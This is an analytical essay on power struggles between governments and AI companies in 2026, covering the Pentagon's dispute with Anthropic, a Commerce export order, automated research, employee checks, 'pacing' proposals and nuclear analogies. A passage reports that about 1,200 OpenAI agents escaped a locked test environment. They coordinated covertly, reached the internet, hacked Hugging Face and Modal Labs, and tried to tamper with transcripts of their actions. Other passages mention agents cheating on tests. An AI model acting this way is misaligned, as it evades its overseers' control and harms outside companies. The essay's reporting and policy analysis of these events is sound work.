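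The incidents behind the majority's decision look minor in the California record. The refusals that the government repeatedly cited there happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the overseas operation. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, makes an argument that does not depend on these incidents. He writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a military cannot plan with confidence if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. This is a good reason to change suppliers, but it doesn't justify cutting Anthropic off from companies whose other work includes military contracts.

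Because the two rulings concern different laws, the Washington ruling did not overturn the one in California. The exclusion under section 4713 remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and as of 20 November they had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small sample.

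In the dispute, the government's leverage over Anthropic came mostly from the threat to the company's business with other customers. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, but Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

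The Pentagon could also turn to other AI companies. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Good substitutes eased the governor's dilemma, because the Pentagon could gain control without giving up much competence.

Anthropic regained some bargaining power in April by having a better model. Its Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and the company briefed several agencies on it before offering it to outsiders. Amodei held talks with senior White House officials on 17 April, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy the model. The Pentagon still reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD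 reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). This shows that part of a government can try to exclude a company whose technology another part badly wants.

### The order of 12 June

Meanwhile, the government was working out how to deal with models as capable as Mythos. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which assigned work to federal agencies but required nothing of developers. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) reported that agencies had until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for companies to engage with the government before releasing a frontier model. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to prepare for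 a classified benchmarking process as well.

Industry helped keep Trump's executive order on AI security mild. A May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners got it, while some industry officials wanted 14. The final order allows up to 30 days (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). Trump postponed the signing planned for 21 May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. The signed version contains no mandatory licensing or clearance for new models (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

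Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Because the order covered even those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic, the company shut off both models for all customers. The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

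The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. This law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but they concerned particular customers. This order was the first to cover every foreigner in the world. A company that receives such a letter has trouble contesting it in public because outsiders cannot read it or judge the evidence behind it.

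The ban lasted 18 days. In its last week the government let Anthropic offer Mythos to more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the order. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, and to assign research teams to deal with the government's concerns. It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. These promises concerned procedure and future models, while Fable and Mythos went back to the users they had before the order.

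Anthropic had thus committed itself to early government testing, which the executive order of 2 June had left voluntary. Other developers could see that they might face similar treatment if they declined. The timing also favoured the government, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a company whose best products the government could switch off with a single letter. But delay also hurt the government, because American agencies and companies had lost a tool they wanted for defending their networks. They were the first to get it back.

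The export order produced promises within three weeks, but the Pentagon still didn't have its clause when the appeals court ruled more than six months after the designation. The export order was a harsher threat because it stopped nearly all use of the company's best models. The demands were also very different. Anthropic could accept early testing without giving up anything it considered essential, but it saw the two military restrictions as part of the reason it existed. Even a strong threat may fail if the other side would rather take the loss than give way.

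### What automated research would change

Research automation could strengthen companies because their internal models would get ahead of the ones officials can see, so officials would understand less of what they were bargaining over. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic shows that officials struggle to assess even existing models. Michael warned in his memo that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic fed it new data and might contain backdoors. But an installed Claude model does not change, and by the summer the government had largely backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to it.

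Ignorance doesn't always weaken officials, however. When the technical claims failed, the government argued that it could not trust Anthropic. A company cannot easily prove that its model has no hidden behaviour, and an official who can't tell whether a model is dangerous may shut it down to be safe. A company therefore gains from private knowledge only if the government has to take its word.

The opposite argument is that automation makes nationalisation practical. If a government took over a frontier developer today, many of the staff could leave, and the government would own models that would soon be outdated. If AI systems did the research, the government would get the research workforce along with the computers. People who want a state-run project like the Manhattan Project usually assume that scientists will agree to join it, but an automated laboratory would not need their agreement.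 Even if the government never nationalised a company, a credible threat to do so could make the company concede more.

AI companies' need for computing power strengthens the bargaining position of the governments that host their data centres. Automated researchers need huge numbers of chips in buildings that cannot move, and the host government can cut off their power or send in the police. The more of a company's work the chips do, the more of the company the government can capture by seizing them. This advantage is smaller if the company spreads its chips over several countries, and governments that host none of them don't have it.

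Export orders may become less effective as research becomes automated. The June order covered foreign staff, so it could have disrupted Anthropic's research as well as its sales. A company with few human researchers would face less disruption to its research. If the government stopped only sales, the company could use the idle chips for research and extend its lead during the ban, provided it could afford the lost revenue.

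Tacit knowledge, practical know-how that nobody has written down, still protects companies because AI agents rely on people for planning and for help with longer tasks. If a government seized a laboratory but lost those people, and nobody else could do their work, the government could not finish any project, however fast AI did the rest. Partial automation may therefore give the remaining experts more leverage than they have now. They would lose most of that leverage when AI took over the last essential tasks. Their know-how would then be in model weights and experiment logs, which a government could seize.

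American law makes it difficult, but not impossible, for the government to seize an AI company. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. Congress could authorize a seizure, but the Constitution would require the government to pay fair compensation, and investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. A government might prefer to get what it wants through orders and contracts, which cost far less and leave the company in private hands. Nobody has tested whether the Defense Production Act could force a developer to remove restrictions from a model.

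Courts are also slow compared with AI. The D.C. Circuit ruled 206 days after the designation. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today, that delay would cover more than five years of progress at the present pace. Whichever side benefits from the conditions in place during a lawsuit could get most of what it wanted before a judge ruled, so temporary orders would matter more than final judgments. In this case, Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the rest, saying that it was reluctant to manage military procurement during an active conflict.

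The government's bargaining power currently depends mostly on having rival suppliers. As long as several developers have models of similar quality, the government can replace one that refuses its terms. The government keeps this advantage if automating AI research speeds up all the developers together. If one company pulls far ahead, the government can no longer replace it and will get worse terms, but will also have much more reason to take the company over.

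The two arguments are therefore less opposed than they look. A government that expects to lose control of a company is like the declining state in Fearon's model. By the same formula, with $W = 9$, a government that is 95% sure of winning a confrontation today would act to prevent a drop of as little as 0.6 percentage points. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because a government can pass new laws later and companies have no armies. But being strong now does not make it safe for a government to wait if it thinks its strength is fading.

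Partial automation probably helps a leading company, especially one well ahead of its rivals. Full automation would help whoever controls the data centres. In the United States, that would probably be the federal government, if Congress supported it and officials had people or trusted AI systems that could run the data centres they had taken over.

### Employees as a check

Building a frontier model takes thousands of people, any of whom can refuse to do something, resign or tell outsiders. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Employee pressure does not necessarily favour caution or formal oversight,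 since OpenAI's employees overruled the board.

Staff have also influenced the dispute over Claude. Employees of OpenAI and Google, both rivals of Anthropic, filed a brief supporting it in a personal capacity. In California, a group of 38 people working in AI warned that the government's measures would discourage experts from speaking openly about dangerous uses of the technology.

Automation weakens this check in two ways. AI agents don't resign, so staff have less leverage when they threaten to walk out. Fewer people also know what is going on, so abuses are less likely to be reported. Suppose each person involved in a serious abuse has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is over 99% with 500 people involved, about 39% with 50, and under 10% with 10. The real figure for a small group could be lower, because whoever runs the project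 can choose loyal people. This applies equally to a company hiding its progress from the government and to a government that has taken over a laboratory and wants to use it against its opponents.

AI systems could take over some of the role employees play in checking abuses of power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, asks it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But whoever controls the training can remove that refusal, which is much easier than changing the minds of a thousand employees. The D.C. Circuit also treated the restrictions built into Claude as part of the security risk, so a developer that wants military contracts has a reason to leave such refusals out. Logs are a more promising substitute. AI agents can leave a complete record of their work, and an outside inspector with access to it might learn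 more than any whistleblower could reveal. However, the inspector would need a legal right to see the record, while employees can speak up without one.

### Who controls the company

If a company gained this much power, a few people might hold most of it. Anthropic disclosed its voting structure when it filed to go public on 26 October 2026, and Fortune reported the details that month. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their own company, so public shareholders will have almost no control.

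The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing this vote. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended, so it is less secure than it first appears.

Anthropic's governance structure affects how it bargains with the government. Ordinary shareholders facing billions of dollars in lost sales might have pressed the company to accept the Pentagon's clause. Founders who cannot be outvoted can keep refusing, but they could just as easily make a deal with the government that shareholders and the public disliked. Trustees without shares have less financial reason to go along with either choice. They can replace directors, but they have to learn about a problem first, and they rely on staff for much of that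 information. OpenAI's staff were powerful enough in 2023 to reverse a board decision. If a company's research no longer depended on its staff, the founders and the trust would not face such resistance, and the government would be the main outside limit on them.

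## Who sets the agenda

Governments and companies can bargain only over questions that somebody has raised. Agenda-setting influence is the ability to decide which questions, options and measurements others consider. An actor can have a lot of this influence and still lose every vote.

### Influence before anyone decides

The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz drew this distinction in their 1962 article *Two Faces of Power*. Other researchers had been studying power by picking important decisions and seeing who got their way. Bachrach and Baratz argued that this method misses the people who keep a question from coming up at all. In their example, a professor privately resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting, then says nothing when it comes. Nobody outvotes the professor, and the minutes would show no objection. Critics complained that such power is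 very hard to study because the evidence for it is something that didn't happen.

John Kingdon interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He defines the agenda as the subjects officials are paying serious attention to at a given time, and the alternatives as the responses they consider. Presidents and other prominent politicians do most to set the agenda, while specialists the public rarely hears about supply most of the alternatives. Attention often shifts after a "focusing event" such as a plane crash, and people who already have a proposal ready gain the most from the shift.

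The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 that controlling which alternatives are considered can give someone great influence over the outcome. In an AI version of their model, the strictness of regulation runs from 0 to 10, current law is at 0, and the deciding legislator wants 5. A company that wants 1 and has the only workable proposal can offer 1, and the legislator will accept because 1 is closer to 5 than 0 is. If someone else then proposes 8, the legislator will prefer it to 1, and the company must offer more than 2 to beat it. A rival proposal that could become law can therefore weaken the company's control even if it never does.

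In AI research automation, an actor can gain this influence in three main ways. It can produce the measurements that everyone else relies on. It can choose the terms and thresholds, as Anthropic did when it defined "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice its earlier pace. Or it can convene the parties, which lets it decide who attends and what they discuss.

### One idea's path through 2026

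Anthropic used all three. In May 2026 it promised to publish detailed information about how AI tools had sped up its own work, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, followed on 4 June. Clark explained the purpose in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), saying that the company liked to "socialize the concept" early and wanted lawmakers involved before they started hearing about recursive self-improvement in earnest.

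Some of the evidence came from public benchmarks, which outsiders could check. The rest was previously unreported internal data that only Anthropic could check, including a staff survey and the share of code that Claude wrote. For one measure, a copy of Claude judged whether a coding session had succeeded. Anthropic chose which figures to publish and included many caveats about them.

Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development, and that it expected to use this option if its rivals verifiably did the same. It also promised to organise conversations with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies, and to publish the results. But companies that raise a question publicly do not always control how others present it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause", a much stronger position than asking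 for the option to pause.

Employees of frontier companies took the next step on 28 July, when they published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the world lacked the tools to slow progress deliberately across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The commentator Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the employees were not yet asking anyone to change pace. Fortune (2026) found the letter's language careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the regulatory climate. By the time the letter was published, the government had suspended Anthropic's best models for 18 days and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

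The first day's list had 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories, according to a copy by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, so this was not a dispute between workers and their bosses.

The think tank IFP identified three claims behind the letter: that frontier companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to "pace" is a good response. The letter gave no specific justification for any of them. It relied on a kind of testimony, in that people who see the internal data were worried enough to sign. Outsiders could not check what the signatories had seen, and nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories did not give their names.

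### What "pacing" means

The word "pacing" probably helped gather so many signatures, because someone who wants AI development to stop and someone who only wants it to avoid a weekly shock could both sign in good conscience. A pause means stopping, and a slowdown means going slower than now, but "pacing" could mean either or neither. Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined the term in this sense, according to a letter that Wang and two colleagues later wrote. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes it as a way of slowing the development of the most advanced systems so that safety can catch up. IFP calls the term vague, and IFP's own definition would allow AI capabilities to improve much faster than they do today.

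IFP's definition has two parts. The first is to specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. The second is for the government to give companies that cross a threshold incentives to move chips and staff from that research to other work. A company could serve more customers, build new applications, make its models safer, or help society withstand what they can do. IFP hopes that people who disagree about how fast automated research will go can still agree on what to do if it goes very fast.

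This proposal is much closer to a policy than anything in the letter, but it doesn't specify the thresholds, and its effect depends almost entirely on them. A threshold of twice today's pace might bind Anthropic within months, while one of fifty times today's pace might never bind anyone. Setting a threshold also requires measuring the pace of research, and the companies have most of the data for that.

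IFP tried to check the companies' evidence. It compared Anthropic's internal trend, which bent upward with the Mythos models, with Epoch AI's public index, which had not bent upward by August. IFP also says the length of software task that AI can complete doubles roughly every seven months, while Anthropic reports four months and treats seven as the older trend. Over a year, that length grows 3.3-fold at the slower rate and eightfold at the faster one. IFP concluded that judging the letter's claims takes more than "open letters and private studies from AI companies". It wants Congress to give CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year.

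The same idea appeared in the research literature in September, in the paper by Chan and colleagues on intelligence explosions. Four of its 22 authors list a company among their affiliations: Pachocki at OpenAI, Clark and the economist Anton Korinek at Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft. The others include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known academics in AI. Chan and colleagues rely on what companies have published for the extent of automation inside them. They acknowledge that much of the necessary data exists only inside the companies and that voluntary reporting is incomplete and uneven.

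Chan and colleagues describe possible rules for pacing AI progress. One would limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period. Others would let authorities pause particular research workloads in a data centre, or require an independent evaluation before a company uses a new model internally. They also note that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

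Clark co-wrote Anthropic's June publication, signed the July letter and co-wrote the September paper, and Pachocki was involved in two of the three. Such overlap is normal, because few people know the subject well and Kingdon found that small circles of specialists were behind most policy proposals. But a legislator who came across all three documents might mistake them for independent warnings, although they share authors and some internal data.

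However, company staff did not use this influence only to protect their employers. The September paper asks policymakers to consider mandatory, standardised reporting to governments and outside auditors, including how each company divides its research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Without these figures, nobody can properly estimate the returns to research effort, so outsiders can't say whether an explosion is likely. Anthropic has published how it divides its compute, but existing reporting rules don't require its rivals to do so. This is about as close as one can get to observing Bachrach and Baratz's other face of power, because the public cannot debate figures that companies keep to themselves.

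### What governments put on the agenda

By early December, governments had begun discussing AI's ability to improve itself but had decided very little about it. After a summit in September, the United States and China announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control.

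The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. The two governments have agreed to talk and to have a channel for incidents, and may have agreed on a principle for military use, but neither has announced a limit on automated research. IFP recommends using the dialogue to draw up joint guidelines for rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them. If the governments did so, a think tank would have helped bring a topic that company staff had pushed since the summer into talks between the two leading AI powers.

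Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closest to the companies' own account. In a Prime Minister's Office statement of 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

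The compact is still a proposal, and no other government has signed it yet. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated British AI bill in September, but Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come first. That order makes sense, since national rules might only drive developers elsewhere. It also keeps the bill off the domestic agenda for as long as the international talks last, without anyone having to vote against it.

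In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most drastic proposal in the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The magazine Reason reported in November that Casar had named a narrower ban covering only recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

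Anthropic can hardly have wanted that result when it set out to familiarise lawmakers with recursive self-improvement. The idea is decades old and Casar could have found it elsewhere, so the proposal can't be attributed to the company. But it shows that those who raise an issue may have little control over what lawmakers propose in response. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the bill is the offer at 8. Even if it fails, it could lead companies and moderate legislators to accept stricter reporting rules than they would have offered on their own, as long as they think a similar bill might pass one day. IFP already reasons this way. It warns that if the risks materialise and nobody has prepared, public pressure could produce draconian measures, citing a recently proposed ban on AI data centres.

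### Whether automation gives companies the agenda

One argument that companies set the agenda is that they control the data on their own progress. When people did all the research, an outsider could get a rough idea of a company's progress by counting its staff, papers and products. Now the crucial facts are how much of the work AI does and how much faster that makes it. Only the company can measure these, and it decides what to publish and when. The July letter also depended on employees who knew what was going on, and automation would leave fewer of them.

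But others don't necessarily believe the company that has the data. The June publication appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A claim that its models may soon build their own successors is a warning, but it also makes the company look valuable. Scientific American reports that sceptics saw the publication as a business strategy, meant to draw regulators' attention to the frontier while Anthropic kept racing towards it. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were all joining the "hype train". The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa expected AI to keep progressing, perhaps faster, and saw no real cause for concern.

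A company's self-interest is a reason to check its claims, but it does not make them false. In August, Anthropic described its speed-up more modestly in public than in the private version that METR saw, so hype alone does not explain its claims. That modesty fits a company worried about crossing its own safety threshold or helping competitors at least as well as one that is advertising. Either way, the public got a figure that suited the company and could not see the evidence behind it.

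Incidents have probably influenced governments more than any publication has. On 21 July, a week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment. Roughly 1,200 of them had been working on cybersecurity tests, supposedly isolated from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face for private information, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they also got into a second company, Modal Labs. Sam Altman, a leading advocate of fast development, said that the breach had made OpenAI pause its model training, and later that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

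State legislators responded to similar events in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published on 3 September. They wrote that reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies had thrown the question of public protection "into sharp relief". NPR reports that the Hugging Face hack contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, whose warnings then caught lawmakers' attention.

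These were focusing events in Kingdon's sense, and companies did not choose them. They are also harder to hide than a speed-up in research, because a hacked company may notice and complain, while a laboratory that doubles its pace does not, at first, hurt anyone outside it.

The letter that appeared a week later asked for the means to pace automated research. The more obvious response to a break-out from a test environment would have been better security and rules for reporting incidents. The letter gathered over a thousand signatures within days of the disclosure, which suggests that the idea was already circulating, and in June Anthropic had argued for an option to slow down. It seems that the incident drew attention to the issue and company insiders supplied one of the possible responses. Governments have not simply adopted that proposal, and most of what they have announced concerns human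 control, incidents and independent checks.

Outside evaluators also measure AI, and they don't need a company's permission to test a model once it is on sale. Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons have both contradicted or qualified company claims. Measuring what happens inside a laboratory is harder. The public saw only a heavily redacted version of METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic, and if research became much faster, such a report would be out of date before it was published. To keep up, evaluators would have to work inside the company permanently, and their access would depend on that company.

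### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 tested how far such access can go. METR and Redwood Research had investigated the Hugging Face incident that summer, with OpenAI's permission and using its internal records. The dismissed researchers were Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, the originator of "pacing". Altman had publicly promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. News of the dismissals came out on 1 October.

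OpenAI says the three researchers broke its trust. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI has not published details of the alleged violations.

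The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, deny acting outside their jobs in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter of 8 October to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak reports being told, verbally and without details, that the problem was the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was told that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He says that he removed sensitive details from what he shared, kept his managers informed, and never passed on the company's intellectual property. Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email, which she had permission to use for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove the access, that it failed to do so, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

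All three deny leaking to *The Information*, which had reported in September on concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor a new model. They also say the company was writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. If so, an employee and a manager could disagree in good faith about whether Korbak had broken those rules.

The accounts are hardest to reconcile on METR's role. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to contact with METR. But NPR paraphrased the company as saying that the mishandling of information "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint. METR declined to comment. Each side has reasons to present itself well, and no outsider has seen the findings of OpenAI's investigation, so the public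 evidence cannot settle whether the dismissals were justified or a pretext.

Their effect on outside measurement depends only partly on the answer. A company that lets evaluators in has reason to protect its secrets, and evaluators would get less access if staff could share anything they liked. But evaluators learn a great deal by talking to employees, who know which records to ask for. If employees can't tell which conversations might get them fired, the careful ones will say less. Korbak and colleagues feared this, and also that OpenAI would use the affair to end or narrow METR's work.

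On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilot projects with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models try to subvert their own training or that of their successors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and similar behaviour. The evaluators are serious organisations, and they will examine work that outsiders seldom see.

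The access is nonetheless narrower than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than "employee level" access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme as voluntary but thinks OpenAI is retreating from Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The researchers who feared a narrower scope were therefore partly right, though there is no evidence that the dismissals caused the narrowing.

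OpenAI did make one unusual concession by agreeing that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this an essential part of the arrangement. With this permission, an evaluator that finds no problem in the material it saw can also tell the public what was withheld.

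## The nuclear comparison: monopoly and the state-run project

Comparisons with nuclear weapons also help to set the agenda, because they tend to imply a particular policy. Someone who calls for a Manhattan Project for AI is also suggesting that the government should fund the work, hurry it along and keep it secret.

### Testing an analogy

*Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992) studies how American leaders decided to fight in Vietnam. Three comparisons mattered most: Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938; Korea, where American troops had pushed back a communist invasion; and Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954. Khong argues that leaders used such comparisons to decide what to do as well as to justify it, and often used them badly.

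A better way to use a comparison is to state the conclusion drawn from it, find the features of the old case that produced that result, and check whether the new case has them. The comparison with Korea, which suggested that American troops could hold South Vietnam, left out the feature that mattered most. In Korea the troops had defended a line across a peninsula with sea on both sides, whereas South Vietnam had a long land border and an insurgency inside it.

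People draw two main conclusions about AI from the early history of the atomic bomb. One is that whoever develops the technology first gains leverage over everyone else. The other is that a technology this important calls for a government project.

### What the atomic monopoly achieved

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949. If getting a technology first gives a state leverage, that leverage should be visible in those four years. The table draws on *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter on Soviet behaviour during the monopoly.

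| Year | American warheads | Dealings with the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Truman refuses Stalin an occupation zone in Japan, and Stalin lets the matter rest |
| 1946 | 9 | Soviet troops leave Iran, and Moscow stops pressing Turkey over the Turkish Straits |
| 1947 | 13 | Moscow keeps its East European satellites out of the Marshall Plan |
| 1948 | 50 | Soviet forces block the land routes to West Berlin |
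| 1949 | 170 | Moscow lifts the blockade, then tests its own bomb |

The Soviet Union gave way most easily when the United States had very few atomic bombs, and mounted its most serious challenge after the arsenal had grown. What was at stake explains this better than the number of bombs. Stalin could do without an occupation zone in Japan, but the Western powers were about to create a West German state, which he saw as a threat to Soviet security.

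The monopoly was also weaker than it sounds. Until mid-1948 the United States had only 30 to 35 bombers that could carry the weapon, and they had to fly from foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a simulated attack in late 1948, half of the 303 bombing runs missed by more than 10,100 feet, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy the target. To a large extent, the bomb made up for weakness on the ground, where American planners thought the Soviet army could overrun continental Europe in about six months.

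Washington got much of what it wanted in these years, including a West German state and Soviet recognition of Western access to Berlin. It did not get the free elections that Stalin had promised in Poland. It is hard to say how much of the success was due to the bomb. Truman suggested in his memoirs that a threat to use it had driven Soviet troops out of Iran, but Perkovich (2017), in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, points out that Truman never made such a threat.

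The evidence that the bomb restrained Stalin over Berlin is stronger. Soviet forces left the air corridors open, did not jam the radars that guided the Western airlift, and let food and coal into the western sectors from the Soviet zone. When the airlift succeeded, Stalin accepted defeat instead of escalating. He certainly feared the bomb, although *The Soviet Union versus the United States* concedes that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered a possible American nuclear response when they planned the blockade. The monopoly probably made Stalin careful to avoid war, but it did not stop him from confronting the United States over something he considered vital.

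The American monopoly also gave Stalin a strong reason to end it. The Soviet atomic programme had received few resources during the war. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash effort even though the economy was struggling, and American intelligence badly misjudged how long it would take. According to a history published by the CIA, by July 1948 the agency put the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1950 and the most probable date at mid-1953. The *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* called the earlier date only "remotely possible". The CIA repeated the forecast on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb five days later.

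The Soviet test came almost four years before the date that American analysts thought most likely, but 20 months after the Soviet government's target. The analysts had been open about how little they knew. Leading AI companies can test any model a rival releases, but they know little more about a rival's unreleased models than the CIA knew about the Soviet bomb project.

Fearon's model of preventive war implies that the United States had a strong reason to attack while it still had the only bombs. The military historian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war was widespread among American planners, although leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful national ideal. Truman did not attack, because the United States had too few bombs for a quick victory, the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe, and officials believed the monopoly would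 last for years. This is some evidence that a state whose monopoly is about to end may still choose to wait, but it is weaker than it seems, because waiting might have been less attractive if officials had accurately forecast when the monopoly would end.

### Whether nuclear superiority coerces

Much of the dispute over nuclear leverage depends on the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between deterrence and what he called compellence. Deterrence uses a threat to stop someone from acting, while compellence uses one to make them act, such as to withdraw troops or give up territory. People who expect the leader in AI to gain power over everyone else are mostly talking about compellence.

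*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013) examined more than 200 military threats of this kind from 1918 to 2001 and found that threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. According to Perkovich's review of their later book, nuclear-armed states got their way without fighting 20% of the time, compared with 32% for states without nuclear weapons, and only 16% of the time when their opponent had no nuclear weapons.

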